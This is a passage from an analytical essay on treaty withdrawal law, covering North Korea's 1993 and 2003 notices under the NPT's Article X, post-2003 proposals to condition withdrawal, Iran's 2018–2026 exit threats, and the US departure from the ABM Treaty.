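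Bunn and Timerbaev reject both of North Korea's reasons. They write that the allies had held such exercises many times and that the exercises had nothing to do with nuclear proliferation, especially since the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. North Korea had a partial answer, because the allies had cancelled Team Spirit in 1992 and revived it in 1993, so the exercise was not quite routine that year. North Korea described it as a rehearsal for nuclear war, and its parliament had approved the safeguards agreement in 1992 on the premise that no depositary would threaten the country with nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat against a party is related to the treaty's subject matter, if that subject is read broadly. It is much harder to see how a revived exercise jeopardized the country's supreme interests when earlier ones had not stopped it from joining.

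Bunn and Timerbaev argue that bias among the inspectors, even if real, would not relate to the subject matter of the NPT. That seems wrong, because Article III makes inspections compulsory, and an inspectorate that served one party's military aims would undermine the whole arrangement. North Korea's complaint of bias is weak because it had accepted the special-inspection procedure a year earlier, and the request for an inspection followed from gaps in its own declaration. If a state can treat the discovery of its violation as an extraordinary event, the clause gives the most protection to states that violate the treaty.

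If the withdrawal clause is purely self-judging, none of this matters, because North Korea had decided that its interests were in jeopardy. But Schwelb reads the clause as requiring good faith, and under that reading the timing is strong evidence against North Korea.

### What the notice period achieved

The notice was due to take effect on June 12. On April 1, the day of the depositaries' statement, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. On May 11 the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with the agreement. The vote was 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a history of the dispute on a United Nations website. The resolution threatened no penalty. Bunn and Timerbaev report that China would not agree to compel North Korea to stay in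 the treaty, apparently because it wanted the United States to negotiate.

North Korea rejected the resolution but negotiated with the United States in New York. On June 11, the two governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that North Korea's chief negotiator, Vice Minister Kang, called the statement "historic".

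North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on March 12, 1993, and agreed to stay in the treaty on June 11, 91 days into the 92-day notice period. (Bunn and Timerbaev count 89.) The NPT requires three months' notice. If it had required 90 days, as the Chemical Weapons Convention drafted in the early 1990s does, the period would have ended on June 10, and North Korea would have been outside the treaty the day before it agreed to stay.

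The three-month notice period clearly helped. It gave the depositaries, the IAEA and the Security Council time to respond in turn, and it gave the United States a date by which it had to offer something or see North Korea leave the treaty. But a deadline only helps if somebody is willing to bargain, and North Korea made only a narrow concession. It stayed in the treaty but did not open the two suspected sites. During the notice period, it had let inspectors in only to service their cameras and other equipment.

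### A party with a "unique status"

North Korea soon argued that suspending its withdrawal notice had changed its obligations. In September 1993, its atomic energy minister told the IAEA, in a message that the United Nations circulated to the Security Council, that letting inspectors maintain their equipment was "more than enough". In a memorandum included in the IAEA's *Communication dated 20 April 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), the foreign ministry said that pausing the withdrawal had given North Korea a "unique status" and that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since June 12, 1993, the day the notice would have taken effect.

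The theory contradicts itself. If the withdrawal had not taken effect, North Korea was still a party to the treaty, and Article 26 of the safeguards agreement kept that agreement in force as long as it remained a party. As a fallback, the memorandum argued that the IAEA had committed a material breach by relying on American intelligence, so North Korea could suspend the agreement under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. It also quoted American officials as accepting the unique status. In those quotations, the officials spoke of understanding North Korea's position and of keeping inspections going, which may have been only a way to avoid the legal argument.

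The IAEA's governing bodies rejected the claim. The UN Security Council was less careful in a March 1994 statement. It welcomed North Korea's decision "to suspend the effectuation of its withdrawal" but did not add that a party that suspends its withdrawal notice has the same duties as any other party.

The 1994 crisis was about inspections. In March, North Korea refused to let inspectors take certain samples at the laboratory where it separated plutonium. On June 13 it left the IAEA, as the agency recorded in *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994). The agency and the treaty have separate memberships, and the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains that North Korea was still a party to the treaty and still bound by its safeguards agreement after it left the agency.

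The talks in New York led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in June 1993, and the planning for war came later, when no notice period was running. Bunn and Timerbaev get this order wrong. In their account, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang in 1993 while Clinton was considering military force, and North Korea then took back its notice just before the three months ran out. But Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994, a year after the suspension, and William Perry, who in their account made the case for force as secretary of defense, took that job only in February 1994. The error affects what we can learn from the case about notice periods, because if Carter's visit had come before the suspension, the threat of war might explain why North Korea stayed.

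Carter's visit opened the way to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. According to NTI, an American nonproliferation organization, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and for shipments of heavy fuel oil until they were ready. North Korea also promised to remain a party to the NPT. The text did not mention the 1993 withdrawal notice, and nobody required North Korea to cancel it.

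### One day's notice

In October 2002, after Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly visited Pyongyang, the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment program. The oil shipments stopped the next month. In December, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out. They left on December 31, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. The IAEA's Board demanded compliance on January 6, 2003.

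North Korea replied four days later. Its *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003) declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal from the NPT", said the country was free of its safeguards agreement, and denied any intention of producing nuclear weapons. At a press conference the same day, Ambassador Pak Gil Yon gave January 11 as the date of exit, according to the United Nations' summary, *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) explains North Korea's argument that it had already served three months less a day of notice in 1993 and had to serve only the remaining day.

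The reasons North Korea gave in 2003 were largely new. It said that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil", that Washington had made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack, and that the United States had stopped its oil shipments. These were better reasons than those of 1993, because the threat of a nuclear strike by one party on another has more to do with a nuclear treaty than a conventional exercise does, and a government could sincerely believe that such a threat endangered national survival. But Bunn and Timerbaev point out that North Korea could not use these reasons and also count the time that had run under its 1993 notice, which contained only the earlier ones. If the new events justified withdrawal, North Korea had to state them in a new notice and wait three months.

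Article X does not mention pausing a notice. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice sent under the Convention's own procedure at any time before it takes effect, and most lawyers would allow the same for a notice under a withdrawal clause. North Korea could argue that a state free to cancel its notice must also be free to take the milder step of postponing it. Read literally, the treaty's requirement of notice "three months in advance" also supported North Korea's position, because the notice was almost ten years old by January 2003.

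The objection is that a notice period exists to give the other parties time to ask what has happened, negotiate, and prepare for a neighbor that no longer accepts limits. If a state could suspend its notice with one day left, it could stay in the treaty for years and then leave overnight whenever it liked. Other states could do the same in any quiet year, with few consequences. North Korea had also promised in 1994 to remain a party, and had received fuel oil in return, which is hard to reconcile with a notice still waiting to take effect. The better view, though no court or treaty body has endorsed it, is that a state may withdraw its notice or let it run, but if it suspends the notice, it must start the full period again to leave.

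If the letter that North Korea sent to the Security Council on January 10 counts as a fresh notice, the three-month notice period ended and the withdrawal took effect on April 10, 2003. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (Du Preez and Potter 2003), written two days before that date, treats it as the day on which the treaty would lose a party for the first time. Under this reading, the treaty still required North Korea to accept inspections until April, so its one-day argument brought it no benefit and added three months of violations.

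Even this reading has a gap, because Article X requires notice to all other parties as well as to the Council. VOA reported in April 2003 that the Japanese government had received no official notification and still regarded North Korea as bound. A strict lawyer might argue that the three-month notice period never began for Japan. It is doubtful that such a formal defect can keep a state in a treaty indefinitely, since every government knew of the announcement within hours and North Korea could fix the defect by sending more letters.

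### Why the Council did not act

The UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures against any threat to the peace, so the Council could legally have responded without deciding whether North Korea had used Article X correctly. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that it could have delayed the withdrawal or attached conditions to it. Either step would have required nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

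The Security Council's president, Jean-Marc de La Sablière of France, received the letter on January 10 and promised consultations the following week, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003). The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Council on February 12 by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. Russia called the referral premature and said it would have voted in favor if Washington had been talking directly to Pyongyang. On February 19 the Council met briefly and referred the case to a group of experts. One diplomat told Reuters that the Council was studying the case because it had never seen one like it. In April, as the three-month notice period was ending, China and Russia blocked even a statement.

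China and Russia thought North Korea's quarrel was with the United States and the two should settle it directly. The Bush administration wanted to treat it as a regional matter, and said it would not reward North Korea for keeping promises it had already made. Pak had warned that his country would consider sanctions a declaration of war. American officials said in February that sanctions were "not an issue right now", so the Council was never close to issuing the kind of order that Bunn and Timerbaev have in mind. The NPT has no executive body of its own, and the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, observed that the treaty's members had no mechanism through which to act when the Council did nothing.

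In 1993, the three-month notice period had produced a resolution and a deal. Article X was the same in 2003, but North Korea's position was different. In 1993 the inspectors' cameras were still running, and North Korea was looking for an offer. By January 2003 it had expelled the inspectors and seen one bargain with Washington collapse. About 8,000 spent fuel rods lay unmonitored at Yongbyon, and North Korea could extract enough plutonium from them for several weapons within months. Its breakout time was therefore not much longer than the notice period, and had begun before it gave notice. Washington was also unwilling to hold the kind of talks that had led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in 1993.

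Ahlström concluded in 2004 that North Korea had suffered no negative consequences for withdrawing. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) records that the UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, but these were a response to the tests rather than the withdrawal.

### Whether North Korea is still a party

Governments have never agreed on whether or when North Korea left the treaty. North Korea says it left on January 11, 2003. Those who accept its January letter as a new notice of withdrawal put the date at April 10. Others hold that it never validly left, because it gave too little notice, told too few parties or had no adequate reason. The IAEA's Board declared on February 12, 2003, that the safeguards agreement "remains binding and in force" (IAEA 2003), but the three-month notice period had not yet ended,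 so the declaration is consistent with an exit in April. In 2005 G8 leaders called on North Korea to "return to full compliance with the NPT", which, as Bunn and Timerbaev note, implied that it was still a member.

The treaty's parties have good reasons to leave North Korea's status open. If they say it has left, they concede that a state can violate the treaty, refuse inspection and then leave lawfully. Treating it as a party preserves the charge that each of its weapons is a violation, but also means that the treaty has a member with dozens of warheads. The parties normally take decisions at their conferences by consensus, and they can get on with other business only if nobody forces a ruling. Former officials can be blunter, and Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation until 2021, writes that North Korea "completed its withdrawal" after being caught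 cheating for the second time.

The Security Council responded to North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, without deciding whether the country's withdrawal from the NPT had taken effect. In Resolution 1718 it demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal", which fits the view that the country never left, and that it "return" to the treaty, which fits the view that it did. The Council also ordered North Korea to act in accordance with the obligations of NPT parties. North Korea has ignored that order, which binds it under the UN Charter whether or not it is still a party to the treaty.

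North Korea no longer relies much on its count of the notice days from 1993. During the Review Conference of May 2026, its UN ambassador, Kim Song, said that the country "is not bound by the NPT in any case" (Gokmen, *North Korea says it's not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation*, 2026). Kim also said that the constitution enshrines North Korea's status as a nuclear-armed state, according to the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt. Disputes stymied the conference (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). In September, a North Korean vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally" (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026).

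China, which blocked action in 2003, still avoids the question. When journalists asked about North Korea's denuclearization, China's embassy in Seoul pointed to Ambassador Dai Bing's November 26 remarks that China's position was unchanged and that states must uphold the treaty's authority (Kim, 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*).

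## Iran and the attempts to put conditions on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After North Korea announced its exit in 2003, other NPT members looked for ways to deter further withdrawals. They could not easily change Article X. An amendment needs a majority vote of all parties, including the five recognized nuclear powers and every party with a seat on the IAEA's Board. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it, and a government thinking of leaving would not ratify. The proposals since 2003 therefore leave the text unchanged and focus on what inspectors, suppliers and the Security Council should do once a state gives notice.

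Iran is now the country most likely to test those proposals. It has not given notice of withdrawal, but its officials have threatened to leave the treaty since 2018, and in 2025 and 2026 the United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites that Iran had placed under inspection.

### Proposals that leave Article X alone

The treaty's members normally meet every five years to review it, and they discussed most of these ideas at the May 2005 conference. The fullest set of proposals was in the European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), which Luxembourg submitted as the "common approach" of the Union's 25 members.

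The EU wanted to stop a state from leaving the treaty and using what it had built as a member to make weapons. It proposed that everything a party had developed for peaceful purposes stay restricted to peaceful use after withdrawal, under continued IAEA inspection. Bunn and Timerbaev support this even where a withdrawal threatens nobody, because the state acquired its facilities while promising to use them peacefully. The legal basis is difficult to establish because a member's safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as its membership, so inspectors would lose their right of entry when it left. The Vienna Convention's protection of existing "legal situations" might cover an imported reactor, but it offers much less support for restricting a plant that the country designed and built itself, because there is no seller or contract.

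The EU went further on imported goods, proposing that a departing state be required to stop using them and that the IAEA supervise a freeze until they were dismantled or sent back. Japan sought a similar result by having suppliers reserve the right to demand the return or "neutralization" of what they had sold. Japan's method looks sounder because the buyer agrees to the terms in the contract, so it requires no new interpretation of Article X. But a supplier can't take back everything. It can recover fresh fuel, but not a reactor that has run for years, which is too radioactive to ship, or training such as the Soviet Union gave North Korean engineering students in the 1950s.

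The United States and Japan also wanted the conference to affirm that a state remains responsible after it withdraws for violations it committed as a member. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General had recommended the same in 2004. This proposal is the easiest to accept because it mostly restates treaty law. A departing government could not claim that withdrawal ends its responsibility for past violations, but the proposal sets no penalty for them.

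In a working paper, the United States proposed that the Security Council meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal to decide on a response and engage the departing state in dialogue. The EU wanted the treaty's members to call the Council the "final arbiter" and to affirm that a withdrawal could be a threat to international peace. Finding such a threat lets the Council order sanctions or force. An automatic meeting would have brought the Council together sooner in 2003, but China and Russia would still have had their vetoes.

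The 2004 panel also proposed that a withdrawal notice should trigger an immediate check on whether the state was complying with the treaty, ordered by the Security Council if necessary. Inspectors would have the three-month notice period to examine the state's declared sites and request access to others. If they found a violation, the Council would be dealing with a breach by a state still bound by the treaty. Other governments could also draw conclusions from a refusal to admit the inspectors. But a state that plans its exit can expel them before giving notice, as North Korea did in December 2002.

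Iran and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 120 mostly developing countries, led the opposition. They argued that Article X gives each party a sovereign right to withdraw, that it already sets the conditions for doing so, and that a review conference has no power to add to them. They also resented new burdens on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers neglected their own promise to disarm. Russia wanted "political measures and procedures" that would make a government think harder before leaving, but did not want to revise the treaty.

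The sovereignty objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Australia and New Zealand argued that parties "should not be able to evade their commitments" by withdrawing, which, taken literally, would abolish the right to leave. Permanent inspection of plants a state built itself looks like a new obligation. But a Security Council meeting and a compliance check take no rights away from the departing state, because the Council can already discuss what it likes and the IAEA can already inspect a member.

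The United States asked for a Security Council response to withdrawal in its working paper, but its delegate Sally Horn told the same conference that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev think this contradicts what American negotiators said in the 1960s, but the position is more coherent than they allow. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans 2021) notes that Washington explained in 2007 that the NPT gives "no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even when the reasons are frivolous. On this view, the withdrawal is valid, and the Council is free to punish its consequences.

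### What governments adopted

The 2005 conference ended without agreement on any of this. The Security Council did more in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously on September 24, 2009, at a meeting of national leaders chaired by President Obama. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", along with the reasons the state gave for leaving. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also urged exporters to require that inspections of supplied material and equipment continue if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement, and encouraged them to reserve the right to demand those items back.

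Most of the 2005 ideas therefore survive in the resolution, though only as encouragement to exporters and a promise by the Council to act without delay on any notice of withdrawal. That promise is untested, because no state has given notice since. The resolution did not create a compliance check or extend inspections to home-built plants, and the Council did not adopt it under the chapter of the UN Charter that it uses for sanctions.

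The 2010 review conference was the last to adopt a final document (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). None of the 64 actions in its agreed plan dealt with withdrawal. Withdrawal appeared only in the accompanying review, for which the conference president took responsibility. The review reaffirmed the right to leave. It also recorded that "many states", a diplomatic phrase that signals a lack of consensus, thought a departing party was still answerable for earlier violations and that suppliers could consider clauses requiring the return of nuclear supplies if a state withdrew.

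Support for some common response to withdrawal widened. In 2015 China, which had shielded North Korea in 2003, joined Japan, Australia and many European governments in sponsoring a working paper at the NPT Review Conference, *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). That conference and the next, in 2022, both failed over other matters.

The conference of April and May 2026 also failed, largely over Iran. The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to the Associated Press report in NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*. The drafters had removed an earlier accusation of "non-compliance", Agence France-Presse reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Iran objected that the text singled it out and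 did not condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. It also had legal grounds to object, whether or not it raised them. The NPT forbids a member to acquire nuclear weapons only while it is a member, but "never", read strictly, would also apply after withdrawal. That would have restricted Iran more than anything the EU proposed for all members.

### Iran's threats, from 2018 to December 2026

Iranian officials began threatening to leave the NPT after the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018. Under the deal, Iran had limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. In January 2020, shortly after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran said it would quit the NPT if the deal's European members took its case to the Security Council.

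On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, because it had failed to explain uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and it is unclear how much of the uranium survives.

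Parliament passed a law later that month suspending cooperation with the IAEA, but Iran stayed in the treaty. It also stayed in September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions through the Security Council. Iran had threatened in 2020 to leave the treaty over nearly the same step.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On March 28 a lawmaker, Malek Shariati, announced a bill to leave the NPT, repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal, and support a new agreement with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Parliament had not met since the war began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Shariati cited the wording of Article X, while another lawmaker, Ebrahim Rezaei, said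 in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and had not protected the country from attack by nuclear powers.

In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them until August 17 to reach a final agreement. They were exchanging strikes again within weeks, and the deadline passed. On September 9 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the move "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China can veto any sanctions.

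Ten days later Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council (not the lawmaker of the same name), said in an interview that American and Israeli actions "allow us to withdraw", according to Report's *Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT* (2026). He added that Iran had made no decision and that the matter depended on Washington's behavior. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) summarizes the terms he gave in the same interview for ending the war: a halt to fighting on all fronts, the release of frozen assets and an end to the American naval blockade.

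That month lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board under its fastest procedure. The Speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had to approve the bill before any debate, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. By October, Ebrahim Rezaei had counted ten such proposals.

Mohsen Rezaei's position had shifted by November 1, when Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported his suggestion that Iran might leave the treaty if military action against it resumed. On November 23, *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026), from the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, relayed comments by Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee. Azizi said that parliament was ready to pass urgent bills giving an exit "legal cover", but that the state's leadership must decide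 first.

Iran has so far decided to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told the Doha Forum on December 5 that Iran was not considering withdrawal, according to ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026). He also said that Iranians were debating whether to change the country's nuclear doctrine, which rests on a religious ruling by Khamenei against nuclear weapons, and called this "a legitimate question". Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate”* (2026) reported the same day that talks with Washington had stalled while intermittent attacks and the blockade continued.

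### Whether the attacks meet the test

When North Korea announced its withdrawal, it complained of a military exercise and biased inspectors in 1993, and of threats and a halt to fuel shipments in 2003. Iran could cite the bombing of facilities under IAEA inspection, the killing of its head of state and a war that has lasted nine months. The difference between these grounds matters only if a state must decide in good faith, as Schwelb and Evans both hold. Joyner (2012), writing about Iran during an earlier crisis, also treats withdrawal as each party's own right, provided its reasons are genuine.

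Attacks on inspected sites are plainly extraordinary, though there is a precedent in Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council condemned that raid, and Iraq stayed in the NPT. There is also little doubt that the attacks on Iran jeopardized its supreme interests, if that phrase refers to a state's survival. Evans argued in 2021 that the killing of Soleimani and President Trump's threat of "the official end of Iran" already gave Tehran a more defensible case for withdrawing than North Korea had. The later attacks strengthen that argument because they hit Iranian territory and the nuclear program itself. Iran's case could still be weak, however, since many governments never accepted North Korea's reasons.

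Iran's case is strongest on the required link to the treaty's subject matter. Iran can point out that it had declared the attacked sites under Article III and that Article IV gives it a right to peaceful nuclear energy. It can also quote Trump, who has said that the purpose of the 2026 war was to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. The United States would find it awkward to argue that the war is unrelated to a treaty with the same purpose.

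The standard withdrawal clause does not require wrongdoing by another state, so Iran could rely on the strikes of June 2025 even if they were legal. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the strikes had no Security Council authorization and were not valid self-defense, since no Iranian armed attack was under way or imminent. The rules specific to nuclear sites give Iran less support. The IAEA's General Conference has said that armed attacks on them "should never take place", but Opinio Juris' *The Erosion of Authority* (2025) explains that the main prohibition in the laws of war covers only nuclear power stations, and only where an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The prohibition therefore does not cover enrichment plants.

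The best argument against Iran is that its own conduct started the dispute. The IAEA Board found it in breach the day before the first bombs fell. Iran's foreign ministry answers, in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), that the alleged non-compliance "stems from" the attacks. That is a fair reply about inspectors' access to the bombed sites, which Iran also restricts on safety grounds, but the attacks cannot explain the uranium traces, which the IAEA had spent years investigating before the war. Still, a breach does not make every later event a pretext for withdrawal. North Korea treated the discovery of its violation as the extraordinary event, whereas Iran would be citing an armed attack, which is a separate event even if the breach helped to provoke it.

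Iran's delay in withdrawing is a smaller problem. If the strikes of June 2025 jeopardized its supreme interests, other governments may ask why it kept reaffirming its membership for the next year and a half. But the clause sets no deadline, because the negotiators in 1963 dropped the one Harriman wanted, and Iran could also cite more recent events from the 2026 war.

Iran could also damage its case by what it says in its notice. "No benefit" is a complaint about the treaty, not an event, and the treaty does not guarantee its members protection from attack. Frozen assets have little to do with nuclear weapons, and if Iran left because the United States had refused to release them, the strikes would look like an excuse. A wish to build a weapon would not prove bad faith in the same way, since Rusk assumed in his example of NATO's collapse that a state might leave in order to arm itself. If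 Iran cited the attacks and openly stated what it feared, its notice would probably satisfy the clause even on Schwelb's reading.

### Medvedev's argument and what outlasts an exit

In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former Russian president, argued in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* that leaving the NPT "removes any international legal liability regarding the development of nuclear weapons". According to a TASS summary of November 23, he relies on Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it, and argues that customary law does not forbid nuclear weapons to such states either. He concludes that a state that leaves is as free as India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

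Much of this is right. Evans, who shows no sympathy for proliferation, also doubts that customary law forbids states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and is not persuaded by a recent argument that this prohibition is a peremptory norm. If a state validly withdraws from the NPT and only then starts to build a bomb, the treaty no longer forbids it.

The word "any" is the problem, because Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties concerns states that are not parties, and a former party is also subject to Article 70. A government would therefore still be liable for weapons work it did before leaving. India, Pakistan and Israel are poor examples because they never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2009 Medvedev, then Russia's president, voted for a version of this rule in Security Council Resolution 1887. That vote is compatible with the article's position only if the article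 is about weapons work that starts after a state leaves.

Other duties come from outside the NPT, so leaving it would not end them. The Security Council can bind any UN member, as it did in 2006 when it ordered North Korea to act as if it were still in the treaty. Iran is a party to the 1963 test ban, so it could not lawfully explode a nuclear device in the atmosphere without leaving that treaty too. Contracts with suppliers last as long as their terms provide.

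If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, these remaining duties would restrain it less in practice than they do on paper. Resolution 1887 commits the Security Council to take up the notice without delay, but Russia and China opposed even reporting Iran to the Council. Inspectors could not check compliance at sites they cannot enter. Return clauses would cover the power reactor at Bushehr, which Russia built and fuels, but not the enrichment program, which Iran developed from black-market designs and its own manufacturing. Iran would still be responsible for the undeclared uranium traces, a breach that no court or council would be likely to act on.

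### A threat without a notice

Once a state gives notice of withdrawal, it has three months to leave or back down, and in the meantime its opponents can organize sanctions or, in Iran's case, prepare another attack. A threat to give notice has no deadline, so the government can repeat it, soften it or attach it to a new demand, and the country is still a member if nothing comes of it. The self-judging clause makes such a threat more believable, because Iran would need nobody's permission to carry it out.

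Iranian officials and lawmakers have in effect taken different roles in handling a possible withdrawal, whether or not anyone planned it. Lawmakers keep withdrawal bills ready, which shortens the time between a decision to leave and formal notice. Mohsen Rezaei names the conditions. Araghchi tells foreign audiences that Iran is staying in the treaty, which keeps diplomacy open. Azizi says the decision belongs to the leadership, so a bill can sit in parliament for months without committing anyone.

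The change in Rezaei's conditions between September and November also made the threat easier to use. In September the United States would have had to act to keep Iran in the treaty, such as by changing its conduct in the war, whereas in November it only had to refrain from a new attack. A government can meet such a demand without admitting that it gave way, and it is hard to tell afterward whether the threat had any effect. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), for example, linked the reduced prospect of a full-scale attack in November to the American midterm elections.

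The visible results of Iran's threats are poor. In 2020 it threatened to leave the treaty if the Europeans took its case to the UN Security Council, but they brought back UN sanctions in 2025. In September 2026 it warned that it would retaliate if the IAEA's Board voted to report it, and the Board did so two days later. Iran stayed in the treaty both times, which gives other governments some reason to discount its next warning. Iran also has less left to threaten to take away, because other states value its membership largely for the inspections, and it has already kept inspectors out of the sites that worry them most. Leaving would still end its promise not to build a weapon and remove the legal basis on which the IAEA demands to return.

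Some Iranians doubt that leaving would serve the country. In Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, the former diplomat Hossein Mousavian notes that 32 officials of earlier governments called in September for immediate withdrawal, and he finds their frustration understandable. But he argues that leaving and deciding to build weapons could expose Iran to attack before it had a credible deterrent, and would strip it of valuable legal and diplomatic protection. Article X adds to the danger of attack because Iran would have to notify every other party, including the United States, three months before it was free of the treaty.

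## The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001 to 2002

The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty on December 13, 2001, waited the full six months and left. It followed every step in the withdrawal clause, so the argument has mainly been about its reasons for leaving. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) called this the only American withdrawal from a major arms-control treaty, which was true until the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019.

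### Why two rivals gave up their defenses

The treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on May 26, 1972, banned any defense of a whole country against long-range ballistic missiles. As the U.S. Department of State (1972) explained to Nixon, each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors in each. Neither could develop or test defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept the one at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, according to NTI.

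The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. Even a missile defense too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first, which would make striking first more tempting. Each side would also build more missiles in response to the other's defenses.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, at first drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), he advised Nixon in May 1969 that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest" because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate after an American first strike. By June 1972 he was telling Congress that limits on defenses would reduce the incentive to add more offensive missiles.

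### An extraordinary event named in advance

In 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,618 launchers for intercontinental missiles, counting those under construction, and the United States had 1,054. A companion agreement froze these numbers for only five years. On May 9, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, formally warned that without more complete limits on offensive arms within five years, "U.S. supreme interests could be jeopardized", and that this "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty" (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972).

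Smith gave an example of an event that could justify withdrawal, which the negotiators of 1963 had not done in their text. The event was clearly linked to the treaty, because Article XI required both governments to keep negotiating on offensive arms. But it was a failure to agree, which the United States could cause by refusing every Soviet offer. It was also unclear whether a missed deadline would be enough, or whether the United States would still have to find that its interests were in jeopardy. The statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union. It worked better as a bargaining threat, because Moscow had pressed for an agreement on defenses and now knew that Washington tied the treaty's survival to limits on offensive missiles.

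The five years ended in 1977 without such an agreement. That November, the US-USSR Standing Consultative Commission (1977), the joint body that oversaw the treaty, completed its first review. The two delegations reported that the treaty served the security of both countries and needed no amendment, and they did not mention Smith's statement.

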